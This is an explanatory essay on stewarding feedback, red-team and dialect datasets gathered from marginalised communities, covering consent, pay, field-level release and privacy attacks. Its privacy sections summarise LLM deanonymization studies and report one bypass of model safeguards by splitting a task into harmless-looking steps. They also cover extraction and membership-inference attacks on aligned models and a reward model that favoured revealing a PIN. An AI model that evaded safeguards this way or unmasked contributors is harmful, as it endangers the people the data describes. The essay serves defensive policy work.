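# Governing access to feedback and red-team data gathered from vulnerable communities

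## What the data is and why its reuse is disputed

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, get most of their abilities from huge quantities of internet text. Developers then shape how a model answers with a much smaller set of data that people create for this purpose, including ratings of answers, prompts that provoke bad answers, and labels that mark a sentence as abusive. This work, usually called alignment, aims to make the model more helpful and less harmful.

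Much feedback and red-team data comes from crowdworkers who do not closely resemble the wider public, and models often work less well and less safely for people outside that pool. Researchers and companies have therefore begun to ask marginalised groups directly for ratings, examples of slurs, adversarial prompts and speech. The resulting datasets can protect these groups, but they can also expose them or enrich others. The dispute is over who controls the datasets after the original project ends.

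### Preference, red-team and dialect data

Preference data consists of people's ratings of model answers or their choices between them. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes one well-known dataset, for which 1,500 people born in 75 countries were recruited. Participants typed a prompt, often on a contentious subject, received answers from up to four models and rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a number from 1 to 100. Every rating links to a pseudonymous profile with the person's age, ethnicity, religion and country of birth, plus a few lines on their values. The profile lets researchers study whose preferences a model follows, but it is also the part of the data most likely to identify someone. Participants earned £9 an hour for a task of about 70 minutes.

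Others give their ratings without pay. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists volunteers on the public website Chatbot Arena among the current sources, along with crowdworkers and the 15,000 survey participants behind Meta's Community Alignment dataset. Two-thirds of the comparisons in that dataset are in languages other than English, including Hindi, according to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025).

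Red-teaming, a term from military and security practice, means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults. In *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe how organisers usually invite a group to elicit bad behaviour from a model, then analyse the results to fix that model and test future ones. Red-team data consists of the prompts, the model's answers and any labels of harm. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked 20 South Korean students and graduates of universities outside Seoul to draw out prejudice against people like themselves. Participants turned their own experience of discrimination into attack strategies. They reported stress and bleaker thoughts about their group, but also a stronger sense of agency. They received $38 for a session of two hours or more.

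Dialect data is text or speech in a language variety that models handle poorly. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) converted 1,843 items from a public test set into African American English, using rules that speakers of the dialect helped check. They gave both versions to 17 reward models, which score answers. Accuracy was on average 4 percentage points lower on the African American English versions. One reward model ranked a refusal above an answer when a request for a partner's iPhone PIN was in standard English, but ranked the answer "1234" above the refusal when the request was "What my partner iPhone PIN?" The study also used 2,019 Twitter posts in the dialect, which an earlier team had collected. The people who wrote those posts are contributors too, even if they never learned that their posts were used.

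### How the data enters safety work

Developers usually use preference data to train a reward model, which scores answers to prompts. If a contributor put one answer at 80 on the slider and another at 35, training adjusts the reward model until it scores the first answer higher, and repeats this over thousands of pairs. The developer then trains a second model, the chatbot itself, to produce answers that score highly. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, skips the separate reward model and adjusts the chatbot on the same pairs. In both methods, the contributors' judgements slightly change a model's numerical weights, and deleting the original file does not undo those changes.

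More than two years after the PRISM participants finished, *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) reused their ratings to train and test reward models by country. Its tests treated a preference as "true country-specific" if it disagreed with a global reward model, though the paper warns that this is a convenience for measurement, not a guide to authentic cultural values. A participant who moved a slider in 2023 probably did not expect the rating to be used as evidence of what a whole country prefers. Such work still has a purpose, because Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, found that reward models match the opinions of several demographic groups poorly and can systematically reward harmful stereotypes.

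Red-team data has more routes into a system, and a recent African dataset takes nearly all of them. Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *AfriGuard*, built sets of safe and unsafe prompts in ten African languages, with about 960 prompts per language for training and about 1,000 for testing. A commercial model, Grok 3, wrote the scenarios and prompts in English, partly to spare people repeated exposure to ugly material. Native speakers judged whether the scenarios were plausible, labelled the prompts and corrected the machine translations. The team then put the data to several uses:

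- Fine-tuning, which means further training on example prompts and suitable answers. One small model's score at telling safe from unsafe prompts in the African languages rose from 75.5% to 86.8%.
- A safety filter, a separate small model that sorts users' prompts into safe and unsafe before the chatbot answers.
- A benchmark, a fixed test that lets researchers compare models. Here it showed that models often "declined" harmful requests in African languages only because their output was garbled, which a careless tester would have counted as safe behaviour.

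The last use gives a steward a reason to restrict access that is unrelated to contributors' welfare, because the test prompts no longer work as a test once a developer trains on them.

### What makes a group vulnerable

The Korean study shows one kind of vulnerability, exposure to abuse aimed at oneself. Speech data can create another by revealing a speaker's identity. Sheppard, Ovalle and colleagues (2026), in *Towards participatory speech dataset curation*, point out that a gender label is routine for most speakers but outs a non-binary one. As evidence that the risk is real, they cite attempts to build an AI "gaydar" and the use of location data to target clinics for trans people. Where the law punishes same-sex relations, a labelled recording could be used as evidence. A pseudonym gives little protection when few speakers share a label. In one analysis of a large public speech collection,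 the gender category "other" held between 8 and 86 speakers, depending on the language.

Someone who needs the fee is in a poor position to bargain over reuse. *Can Data Work be Reparative?* (Chandhiramowuli, Wang and Taylor, 2026) cites ratings from 2025 in which only 4 of 16 online data-work platforms paid at least the local minimum wage. Some communities may also have good reason to distrust a new project because of earlier ones. Sheppard and colleagues recount that field linguists, typically of European descent, long recorded speakers for the benefit of their discipline and gave little back.

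A claim about what "the community" wants needs evidence, including who was asked, because members may disagree with experts and with one another. People who stutter, in the StammerTalk project, argued for public release of their recordings, while experts on speech data from people with neurological disorders had called for strict security. Queer speakers may disagree among themselves, because publication can invite attack but can also be a way of being out and proud. Most contributors to the slur and safety datasets of Tattle, an Indian civic technology group, would let social media platforms use the work for free, but one wanted more control.

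### How practitioners make and pass on red-team data

*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) is the closest look so far at the people who receive red-team data. The researchers found 107 red-team datasets and code repositories on public sites. Universities alone produced 39 of them, universities and companies together 34, companies alone 19, and open-source communities 15. The researchers then interviewed 22 practitioners, 12 who had created datasets and 10 who had reused existing ones. All had a computer science background, 15 were doctoral students, and none reported working with experts from other fields on red-teaming.

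The interviewees chose datasets for mundane reasons. Either a dataset was available at the time, or earlier papers had used it and a fair comparison required the same material. In choosing a dataset, they also adopted its definitions of harm. Two interviewees used AdvBench, a set of 500 adversarial strings, and another used BeaverTails, which has 14 categories of harm. One filtered conversations through OpenAI's moderation tool and then through Llama Guard, Meta's safety filter, so which conversations were kept depended on two companies' ideas of harm.

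Building a dataset from scratch did not remove the problem. One team making a dataset about stigmas kept the ones that seemed reasonable to its own members and to people living in the United States. Another interviewee noticed anonymous users on an online forum discussing how to "tame" a chatbot, and his team collected their posts as data. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues report that the question of "risk for whom" often went unaddressed.

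The study's sample is weighted towards academics with popular public datasets. Only three interviewees came from industry, so the study provides little evidence about what companies do in-house. The interviews covered how people build and evaluate data rather than how they handle consent. The findings are still useful to anyone drafting terms, because they show that later users copy rows and categories into new datasets and rarely question either. Contributors therefore need influence before the first release if they are to have any.

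### Owning, holding, licensing, granting access and having a say

Arguments about control often conflate five things that five different parties can hold. Suppose a university pays forty speakers to write prompts in their dialect and uploads them to Hugging Face, a website where researchers share models and datasets.

Owning the data means having legal rights to exclude others from it or to sell it. These rights cover data only in part. Copyright may cover a written prompt or the collection as a whole but is unlikely to cover a rating alone, and privacy law can give people rights over information about themselves without making it their property. Holding the data means having a copy, as Hugging Face does in this example, along with everyone who has downloaded the file. Licensing means giving permission for use on stated terms, which requires rights in the data or authority from those who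 have them. Granting access means letting someone reach the data, through a download link, a password or a secure computer. A leaked copy gives a person access without a licence, and a licensee may have no access if the download link is dead.

Having a say means having a voice or a vote in the other decisions, and the forty speakers may have neither even if a contract calls them owners. A steward is whoever decides who may use a dataset and on what terms, whether or not they own the data. In the example, the steward is the university, which gave up most of its power over access when it uploaded the file for anyone to download.

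Terms like "ownership" can mislead even careful people. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues write that building a dataset from scratch gives practitioners the most "control and ownership", which treats the researchers as the owners. Sheppard and colleagues do better by dividing the issue into plain questions for contributors to settle, such as whether the data will be public, what uses are allowed, how it will be stored, and how a person can withdraw a recording.

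### What the parties want

Contributors may want protection, credit, money or the widest possible use of their data, and these aims conflict. Azime and colleagues thank their annotators by name for each language, but naming contributors to a dataset of queer speech could put them in danger.

The sharpest complaint on the contributors' side is about who profits. Dalal, Hall and Johnson (2024), in *Provocation*, imagine Thuy, an activist in Vietnam who labels photographs of cultural artefacts so that a company's image generator will depict her country properly. The company pays her once, improves the product and puts it behind a paywall. Thuy and her neighbours are then "sold back models" that their labour improved, and textbook publishers who can now generate accurate pictures may stop hiring Vietnamese advisers. Dalal, Hall and Johnson call the case speculative and concede that nobody can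 yet be sure community feedback improves a model at all. The case therefore shows how contributors could lose out, but not how often they do or how much money is involved. The complaint is strongest where the work was unpaid or badly paid and the product is expensive, and weaker where a project gives something usable back, such as the AfriGuard filter, which is small enough to run on the modest computing power common across Africa.

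Researchers need to reproduce results from the same data and code, and to audit datasets and models, which means checking independently that they are what their makers say they are. Because Anthropic released its "helpful and harmless" preference data openly, *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) could examine how well those preferences improve safety, in what its authors believed was the first external audit of a preference dataset. The finding that reward models serve speakers of African American English worse also depended on a public test set and on models that outsiders could run. Closing off all access would protect contributors from some harms, but it would also shield developers from this kind of scrutiny.

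Developers want to train on the data, combine it with other data and keep the resulting models without asking again. Profit is an obvious motive, but there is also a decent argument for allowing this. If no company may train on a dialect dataset, the products that most speakers use will stay as bad as they were. Developers who find the terms too onerous can use synthetic feedback instead, in which one model rates another. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* observes that this moves decisions from contributors to the judging model and whoever writes its instructions.

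Some organisations, such as Ushahidi, face all of these pressures at once. Its software has gathered public reports of violence, disasters and election problems since 2008, and it has to decide whether to open its datasets to AI developers. In *Angela Oduor Lungati on rethinking openness in the age of AI*, its director says her instinct is still to share, because African languages and contexts are so underrepresented, but that releasing the data without safeguards could endanger the people who sent the reports and let others capture the value. Much depends on whether outsiders can use and check such data without taking a copy.

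### Three candidate answers

Under gated access, users identify themselves and accept conditions before they see the data, and the steward may also have to approve each request. Databrary, a library of videos of children's behaviour, admits researchers only if they have had ethics training and belong to an institution with an ethics review board.

A community data trust places the data, or rights over it, with trustees who have a duty to act for the beneficiaries. The trustees can refuse a use that a university or company would have allowed, but somebody has to pay them and check whom they really represent.

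When a research network stewards the data, decisions stay with people who speak the languages and also build tools for them. Masakhane, the African network that many of AfriGuard's authors belong to, is one example. Its members need data for their own work, so they have a stake in sharing that other contributors may not have.

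## Weighing the harm of sharing against the harm of withholding

Whoever the steward is, a whole dataset is too large a unit for deciding what to release. One file of preference or red-team data can hold some columns that would harm nobody if published and others that could get a contributor fired. A steward who makes a single decision for the whole file will either expose people or withhold harmless material that researchers need.

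### Going through the fields

The steward first lists every field, including easily forgotten ones such as timestamps, file names, and the code that links one contributor's rows. Beside each field, the steward writes who would suffer if a hostile reader had it, how they would suffer, and what useful work would stop if no outsider had it. The steward then looks for a less detailed version that would support the same work, such as an age band instead of a birth year. People from the contributors' community should also review the list, since an outsider may not know that a market's nickname identifies one village. The table gives a starting point for six common fields.

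| Field | Who could suffer, and how | What stops without it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt text | The contributor, through details of work, place or family; anyone the prompt names; the whole group, if the prompt is an insult or attack that works | Safety tests; training on dialect |
| Model answer | Seldom the contributor, unless the answer repeats details from the prompt; strangers, if it gives usable instructions for harm | Checks that the harm labels are right |
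| Rating | The contributor, whose beliefs or group membership it may suggest | Training and auditing reward models |
| Free-text reason | The contributor, who may explain a judgement with a piece of life history; relatives and employers who appear in it | Understanding why people disagree |
| Demographic label | The contributor, above all one with a rare combination of traits; the group, if someone trains software to pick out its members | Finding out whom a model serves badly |
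| Voice | The contributor, whom acquaintances may recognise and software may imitate | Speech recognition for that variety |

Some ratings can harm the rater if shared, even though they look harmless. Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* that a choice between two answers to a political or ethical prompt can reveal the rater's beliefs or group membership, which could lead to harassment or job discrimination. A choice between two cake recipes, by contrast, reveals next to nothing, so the steward has to assess ratings by topic.

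Voice is the hardest field to anonymize, because an editor can't simply delete the identifying parts as they could in a transcript. As Lin, Tsai and colleagues (2026) explain in *Toward Fair Speech Technologies*, the same sound carries both the words and the speaker's identity, accent and mood, and crude attempts to remove these traits often make the recording unfit for its purpose.

### How few details single someone out

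Fields that are safe alone may not be safe together. Suppose a language has 200,000 speakers, and a dataset gives each contributor's profession, district and age band. If 5% of speakers share a contributor's profession, 2% live in her district and 10% fall in her age band, the number who fit all three is

200,000 × 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.10 = 20.

Adding a trait that 5% of speakers have, such as twins in the family, cuts the figure to 20 × 0.05 = 1. None of these facts is secret, and a contributor could mention all four in one free-text answer. Real populations give similar results. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites Latanya Sweeney's finding that postcode, birth date and gender were enough to single out 87% of people in the United States.

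The multiplication assumes that the traits are independent, so that people in one profession are no more likely than others to live in a particular district or be a particular age. This is seldom true. Suppose the contributor is a fisher in the harbour district, where 20% of fishers live, rather than the 2% assumed. Then 2,000 fishers live there, 200 of them are in her age band and 10 of those have the last trait, ten times as many as the multiplication suggested. A fisher in a hill district of the same size is much worse off. The multiplication predicts 200 fishers there, but there may be only two, in which case her profession and district nearly identify her. The error is most dangerous for people with unusual combinations of traits, who were already the easiest to identify.

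Even if the traits are independent, the figure of one matching speaker is only an average. A contributor who fits the description has about a 37% chance of being the only speaker who does, and otherwise she shares it with one or a few people. Sharing it gives her little protection, because someone with three candidates can ask around. The starting population can also be far too high. If people know that the project recruited through a single church with 400 members, the relevant population is 400, and two traits may be enough to identify her. Where a census or membership list exists, the steward should count how many people actually share each combination of traits instead of relying on the estimate.

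### What language models can do with a transcript

Matching a story to a person used to take a skilled investigator hours, which protected most people most of the time. Three studies from 2026 show how much that protection has weakened. All three used 1,250 interviews about AI at work that Anthropic published in December 2025 after redacting some details.

Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used a language model to pick out the 24 of the 125 interviews with scientists that mentioned published work. A second model then searched the web for the publications. It found the right one in six cases, at a cost of less than 50 cents and about four minutes per interview. Some of the works were dissertations, which have a single author. Li bypassed the models' safeguards by splitting the task into steps that each looked harmless. Being identified could harm some interviewees, who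 had implied criticism of colleagues or described uses of AI that an employer or journal might forbid. Anthropic replied that participants had consented to the release of their raw transcripts, and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

Lermen and colleagues tested their system on 33 of the scientists' interviews and judged that it named nine people correctly and two wrongly. Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm those figures, so they also ran a test with known answers. They took 338 people who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages from Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, and removed the direct identifiers from their Hacker News profiles. A model with web search named 226 of them correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, at $1 to $4 per profile. Lermen and colleagues concede that people who link to their LinkedIn pages are easier to identify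 than most users. In a related test that matched LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts, the share of correct matches fell only from 68% to 55% when the pool of candidates grew from 1,000 to 89,000.

The most careful measurement is in *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026). Wen and Li first ran all 1,250 Anthropic interviews through a model with web search and kept a match only if at least three of four runs named the same person. That left 43 interviews, or 3.4%, again with no way to confirm the names. They then built 822 artificial interviews around real people who had invited questions on Reddit and linked to pages about themselves, and removed the names. The five best models identified 47% to 48% of these people. Three models whose weights anyone can download identified 15% to 28% without web search, using only what they had learned in training.

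Cleaning the text gave only partial protection. Wen and Li used standard software to mask names and places in 143 interviews that at least one model had solved, and at least one model still solved 85% of them. Replacing personal details with plausible false ones worked better, cutting average accuracy from 75% to 34%, but some models detected the contradictions and treated them as transcription errors. False details also ruin the data for research on the contributors' circumstances.

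These percentages do not carry over directly to a dataset from a marginalised community. Everyone in the artificial interviews had a public presence online, and the models identified professors far more often than actors. A market trader with no web page is probably harder for a search engine to find. The person likely to recognise her is a neighbour, a relative or a local official who has heard the story before, and none of the three studies measured that kind of recognition. An activist or community journalist, however, is much like the people in the tests. A model that names the wrong person also does harm, because it attributes someone else's words to a stranger.

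The risk of identification depends on how much data is linked to a person as well as on what the data contains. When Lermen and colleagues matched Reddit users across film forums, they identified 3% of those who had mentioned one film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more. A contributor code that links fifty ratings or prompts to one person gives an attacker the same advantage, even if each row reveals little. Removing the code from the public version breaks that link, but researchers then cannot tell whether fifty complaints came from fifty people or from one.

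### What a trained model can give away

A steward may keep the file private but let a developer train on it and publish the resulting model. How much of the data leaks through the model depends on the training method, the kind of data and whether outsiders can download the model's weights.

Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2024), in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, tested whether someone who has a preference record (a prompt with a preferred and a rejected answer) can tell if a model was trained on it. The attack compares the model with a version from before the preference training. If training has raised the probability of the preferred answer unusually far above that of the rejected one, the record was probably in the training set. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the attack scored 0.93 against a model trained on programming questions with direct preference optimisation, but only 0.52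 when the training used a separate reward model. On film reviews, an easier task, it did little better than chance against the same model under either method.

The attacker in this experiment needs both the record and the earlier model, and learns only that the record was used. That leak is small for most people but could be serious if membership in the dataset is itself the secret, as with prompts written by undocumented migrants. Feng and colleagues also show mathematically that smaller datasets carry a higher risk, which is a particular concern for small communities.

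Other attacks recover text that the attacker did not have. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave downloadable models only the marker that opens a user's turn and let them continue. Many of the outputs were near copies of fine-tuning examples, and some were exact copies of reinforcement learning questions. Because of small changes in the text, a word-for-word comparison would have missed at least nine-tenths of the matches. Examples with many near-duplicates were more likely to be recovered, so a one-off personal story is probably safer than a slur template with forty variants. The attack does not work directly on models available only through a company's website, because the company controls those markers.

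*Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (Pappu, Porter and colleagues, 2024) found that preference data was less likely to resurface when it was used to train a reward model than when the model learned from the preferences directly. Examples that a model had already memorised during fine-tuning mostly stayed memorised. Red-team prompts that go straight into fine-tuning therefore deserve more caution from a steward than ratings that only train a reward model, particularly if the developer keeps the reward model private.

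However, a reward model can retain traits of the people whose choices it was trained on. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained reward models on many different portions of PRISM and Community Alignment and compared their accuracy on pairs they had and had not seen. On Community Alignment, accuracy on unseen pairs dropped sharply for raters with no more than secondary education, most of whom had joined in a second round of recruitment. The models had learned this group's traits from its prompts and choices, without receiving the education label. Nobody has shown that an outsider could use such a model to identify a specific person, but removing a demographic column from the data does not prevent the model from learning the group's traits.

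A model that passes a leakage test at release may still reveal private data after further training. *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* (2026) describes a model that refused to give a real person's email address, then produced it after further training on unrelated facts. The address came from the text used in the model's first stage of training, so the result may not hold for preference data. Still, it suggests that a steward who permits a model's release should expect later versions to behave differently.

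Developers can reduce leakage by adding random noise during training, a technique called differential privacy. Jiang and colleagues found the standard form almost useless: the trained model ranked 55% of unseen pairs correctly, against 64% without protection and 50% for random guessing. Their own method hides only which answer the rater preferred, and at a strict setting it reached 63.6% on a small model, against 64.8% without protection. At that setting, any given training result is at most 2.7 times as likely under one preference as under its opposite. The method assumes that the prompts are public or harmless, which is false if community contributors wrote them about their own lives. It also protects one rating at a time, so someone whose twenty ratings all point to the same belief gets much weaker protection.

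### Harm without names

Even perfect anonymity would leave the group exposed, because people can misuse the data without knowing who contributed it. A list of slurs with their misspellings and coded forms helps a platform catch abuse, but it also gives harassers new words and shows them which ones the filter already detects. The attacks that Kim and colleagues' Korean participants wrote could train a model to resist regional prejudice or to produce it more fluently. Consent from forty contributors also does not cover the rest of the group, who will face the same slurs.

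Voice data combines both kinds of harm. Recordings of a few people can be enough to build a synthetic voice for a whole language, and someone whose voice is cloned may hear it used to advertise loans. Lin and colleagues describe companies training on professional voice actors' recordings without permission, then selling synthetic voices that replace the actors. In a small language with only a handful of paid announcers, one such product could take most of their work.

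Dialect data can also help people profile speakers. One team built a large collection of tweets in African American English by inferring from locations and social networks which accounts belonged to African Americans. The same tweets could train a classifier that guesses a writer's race from a paragraph, and an employer or landlord could use it. Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025), in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, note that Black Americans have long faced discrimination at work and in school because of how they speak and write. They also cite experiments in which language models judged users of the dialect more harshly on employability and criminality. Software that understands a dialect better can help its speakers when they phone a call centre, but it can also help whoever is wiretapping them.

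For each of these harms, the steward should ask how much the release would add to what is already possible. Sandoval and colleagues gave three ordinary models two to five examples of African American English and had Black Americans judge the results, which they found about as authentic as real transcripts. Anyone who wants to fake the dialect in writing can therefore already do so, and another thousand everyday sentences would add little. A list of new coded slurs that no filter or forum has yet collected would add more. The answer also depends on the language. A corpus that adds almost nothing for English could be the first usable one for a language with 200,000 speakers.

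### What withholding costs

Closed data harms speakers of badly served dialects in ways that seldom make the news. Sandoval and colleagues report that in 2020, speech recognition from companies including Apple, Amazon, Google and IBM got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for White speakers. Companies have since replaced those systems, so the figures don't show the size of the gap today. But *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers* (Cunningham, Adjagbodjou and colleagues, 2025), a review of 44 papers, describes a continuing disparity, with consequences that extend to content moderation and policing. For accented speech in general, Lin and colleagues point to medical dictation, where mistakes include wrong drug names and doses.

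Text models have a related fault. Mire and colleagues found that reward models are less accurate on African American English and often score it below the same content in standard English. A chatbot trained on those scores learns to avoid the dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six downloadable models on 17,479 tweets paired with standard English versions. All six were more likely to continue a dialect sentence in standard English than in dialect. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", for example, five were more likely to continue with "I'm going to stay in my room" than "Imma stay in my room". When labelling tweets as positive, negative or neutral, the models gave the two versions different labels in 15% to 53% of cases, depending on the model. Poor translation could explain some of these differences, but for one model, controlling for translation errors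 raised agreement only from 85% to 87%.

None of this shows how much harm it would do to withhold one particular dataset. A measured bias is evidence of a problem, but the steward still needs a reason to think that this data would help fix it. Sometimes there is one. The researchers who tested the six models used 7,000 of their sentence pairs to work out how each model represents the difference between the dialects, then used that to steer the model towards the dialect while it ran. This moved the models about twice as far towards matching the user's dialect as the best alternative did. AfriGuard's prompts improved safety in a similar way.

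These repairs needed text. The method for correcting the dialect bias uses pairs of sentences and doesn't require the writers' ages or addresses. Demographic labels help show which people a system is failing. Verhoeven and colleagues could trace the problem with less educated raters only because the dataset recorded education. If a steward publishes the text but withholds the demographic profiles, the data will keep most of its value for repair but lose much of its value for audits, unless auditors can access the profiles another way.

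Adding up the benefits and harms to everyone affected favors release too heavily when the group that benefits is large. African American English has over 30 million speakers, so even a small benefit to each would outweigh the ruin of forty contributors. Most of the people who would gain are also not the ones who took the risk. A better rule is to refuse any release that puts an identifiable person at risk of serious harm if restricted access would deliver most of the benefit. When the harm is small or unlikely, the size of the benefit should count, and an overly cautious steward can do real damage by ignoring it.

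### Open, restricted and never released

Nobody can recall a public file, so the steward should make a field open only after trying and failing to describe a plausible serious harm from combining it with everything else that is public. A field should be restricted if outsiders need it and the danger depends on who has it. The steward should never release a field that could lead to violence, prosecution or the loss of a livelihood and that no outside user needs in raw form. Such fields include names, contact details, payment records and the key linking codes to people, and it is safest to delete them once the project no longer needs them.

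Applied to the six fields, this gives the following defaults:

- **Prompt text.** Everyday dialect prompts can be open after a speaker has read them for personal details. Working attacks and new slur lists are restricted, with a few examples and the totals in public.
- **Model answers.** Open, apart from those that repeat a contributor's details or give usable instructions for harm.
- **Ratings.** Open on ordinary topics, without the code that links one person's rows. Restricted on religion, politics, sexuality and anything else that people in that place are punished for.
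- **Free-text reasons.** Restricted. A summary of the themes can be public.
- **Demographic labels.** Open as totals for groups large enough to hide in, restricted row by row. Exact birth dates and addresses are never released.
- **Voice.** Restricted, preferably in a secure environment where approved users cannot download it. Never released if recognition could endanger the speaker. Open if speakers who understand the risk of cloning want that, as the StammerTalk contributors wanted their recordings public.

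When the steward is unsure about a field, it starts as restricted, because it can be opened later. That default needs a review date, or the field will stay closed because nobody looks at it again. A review can also lead the steward to restrict data that was open. Li points out that more of the scientists will become identifiable as their papers appear, and Wen and Li found that models became much better at identifying people between April 2025 and July 2026. A yearly review seems reasonable for anything restricted and for any open collection that is still growing.

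If the contributors have agreed, the steward can try the attack on a sample before granting access to a text field. Two of the five best-performing models in Wen and Li's tests were downloadable, so a steward with enough computing power can run the test without sending the text to an AI company. The web searches are harder to keep private because each query sends part of someone's story to a search engine.

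## Agreeing terms with contributors before collection

A steward's decisions about each field must fit what the contributors agreed to when they gave the data. That agreement is easiest to reach before anyone writes a prompt. Afterwards, the project has its data and has spent its budget, the contributors have moved on, and people start treating their silence as permission. The project and its contributors need to settle what the data is for, whether anyone may make money from it, whose names appear, what the work pays, who decides about unforeseen uses, and how a person can withdraw.

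### The choices and what speaks for each

The narrowest permission covers a single named use, such as testing chatbots in Hindi. Contributors can picture that use, so they understand what they are agreeing to. But nobody can list in advance every study that will matter, and a purpose written too tightly may even rule out reproducing the project's own results. Permission for any use avoids that problem, but it asks people to accept uses they can't imagine. This happened to the PRISM raters whose slider ratings were later used to represent their countries' preferences. A workable compromise is to let contributors accept or refuse each kind of use on a list: testing models, training safety filters, training chatbots, and research on the language. The list should also name uses that stay forbidden, such as software that identifies members of the group.

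Forbidding commercial use stops companies from profiting from cheap labour, but it keeps the data out of the products that most speakers use. It also shuts out small local firms, and it is hard to apply to a university laboratory funded by a technology company. A project can set different terms for different uses, for instance by letting companies test their models on the data for free but charging them to train on it. Contributors need to hear which arrangement the project plans and who would receive the money. Their answer can then be written into the licence as enforceable clauses.

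Pay varies so much that a project should publish its rate. *GENDIS* (2026), a dataset of YouTube comments about gender, reports that its Indian annotators earned 400 rupees (about $4.40) a day, while Kenyans earned $10 to $14 and Nigerians $8.60. All nine annotators received standard institutional rates for short-term consultants in their country, so readers learn little if a project says only that it paid "standard rates". Hourly pay suits work that needs discussion, while payment per item suits people who fit the work around other jobs, though it rewards haste.

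The fee should cover only contributors' time and skill. If a project pays extra for permission to resell the data, the people who most need money will give up the most rights over their data. If the data later earns money, all contributors can share those earnings on the same terms.

Contributors can let the steward decide on unforeseen uses, ask to be consulted, vote, or require the project to ask each of them again. Letting the steward decide is quick and takes little work, and it works as long as the steward deserves the trust. Asking everyone again respects each person most, but one changed phone number can block a harmless study. A vote is a compromise between these two, but it reduces privacy because the project must keep contact details that it would otherwise delete. Someone outside the project, such as a community organisation, could hold the list.

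Consent forms often don't distinguish between the several things withdrawal can mean. *FairI Tales* (2025), a test of bias in Indian contexts, is a respectable example of minimum terms. Its annotators knew that the material might be offensive, gave explicit consent, could withdraw at any time and knew that the datasets would be public. Under such terms a contributor can stop working, but no one can recall her labels once strangers have downloaded them, and removing data from trained models is harder still. An honest form therefore gives a date until which contributors can remove anything for any reason, and explains that the steward can afterwards remove their data only from future versions. If each contributor keeps a random code that marks her rows, she can ask for their removal without giving her name.

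The remaining choice, between credit and anonymity, depends heavily on what people write and how the project found them.

### Tattle's two datasets

Tattle took more care over its contributors than most projects do, but it still faced the question of control late. Chandhiramowuli and colleagues followed the group from April to December 2024 as it worked on two datasets.

One dataset was a list of more than 650 slurs in Hindi, Tamil, Malayalam and Indian English, with notes on how severe each slur is, whether people use it casually and what makes it offensive. Eight to ten people from four feminist media organisations met on Zoom for an hour a week and filled in a shared spreadsheet together. Tattle paid the organisations. The contributors also changed the labels, proposing "profession" as an addition to existing categories such as caste and religion because several gendered insults demean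 sex work.

The other was a set of 2,000 Hindi prompts for testing whether chatbots respond safely on two subjects, hate and sex-related crimes. Tattle made it for MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that builds AI benchmarks and keeps some of its test prompts hidden. The 23 contributors (24 in Tattle's own report) included social workers, journalists, fact-checkers and psychologists, many of whom belonged to marginalised communities or worked closely with them. They met online six times, for up to 90 minutes each time.

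Tattle Civic Tech's *AI Safety Benchmark Datasets in Hindi* (2024), the final report to MLCommons, describes how much influence the contributors had over the content. Tattle chose hate as the first subject, and the contributors picked the second by voting on five options. They then objected to a strictly legal definition of sex-related crimes because it would exclude acts such as marital rape, which is not an offence in India. Tattle let them write about any act they believed was or should be a crime. The contributors also pointed out that some factual answers about crimes are dangerous, although MLCommons' standard treated them as safe. Indian law forbids identifying a rape victim or revealing the sex of a foetus, and many people had searched online for victims' names. Tattle added prompts that ask for such facts.

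Contributors earned 1,200 rupees an hour (about $13.50), roughly ten times the industry rate in India. A *GENDIS* annotator in India would have taken three days to earn that much. Fewer people came than Tattle had budgeted for, so it shared out the remaining money, which raised the pay for a 90-minute workshop from 1,800 to 2,732 rupees. At that rate, the total would have been about 377,000 rupees, or $4,200, if all 23 had attended all six workshops. Tattle nevertheless concluded that funders would find its approach too expensive for larger datasets. The founder of another data-work firm told Chandhiramowuli and colleagues that new companies win contracts by quoting very low rates, which puts anyone who prices the work fairly at a disadvantage.

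Most contributors interviewed were content with the fee and cared more about the cause. One, an assistant professor, compared the fee to "a gift or a prize" and added that people without a salary might see it differently. A writer and technology policy consultant who had worked on an earlier project declined to join this one because she expected higher pay. Interviews with people who accepted a rate will make it look more acceptable than it was.

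Tattle Civic Tech limited exposure to the material by opening the working documents only during workshops and, at first, leaving a week between sessions. It then held the three workshops on sex-related crimes within twelve days, and participants found those harder. Tattle had budgeted for trauma-informed counselling and arranged it with The Alternative Story, an Indian mental health organisation, but Tattle reports that participants learned of the offer only at the end. Some took it up. A project that has already budgeted for counselling loses nothing by announcing it on the first day, and participants might then use it when the work is hardest.

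How the prompts were written also complicates any right to withdraw them. By the project's own count, contributors wrote 852 of about 2,000 prompts in full. Staff wrote many of the others from stereotypes contributors had described, or by filling templates with different slurs. If a contributor withdraws a template, should the forty prompts made from it go too? If four people wrote a prompt together in a shared document, can one of them remove it? Neither question has an obviously right answer, but a group can choose a rule in ten minutes before collection, for example that joint work stays in unless most of the people who wrote it object.

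### When contributors would rather not decide

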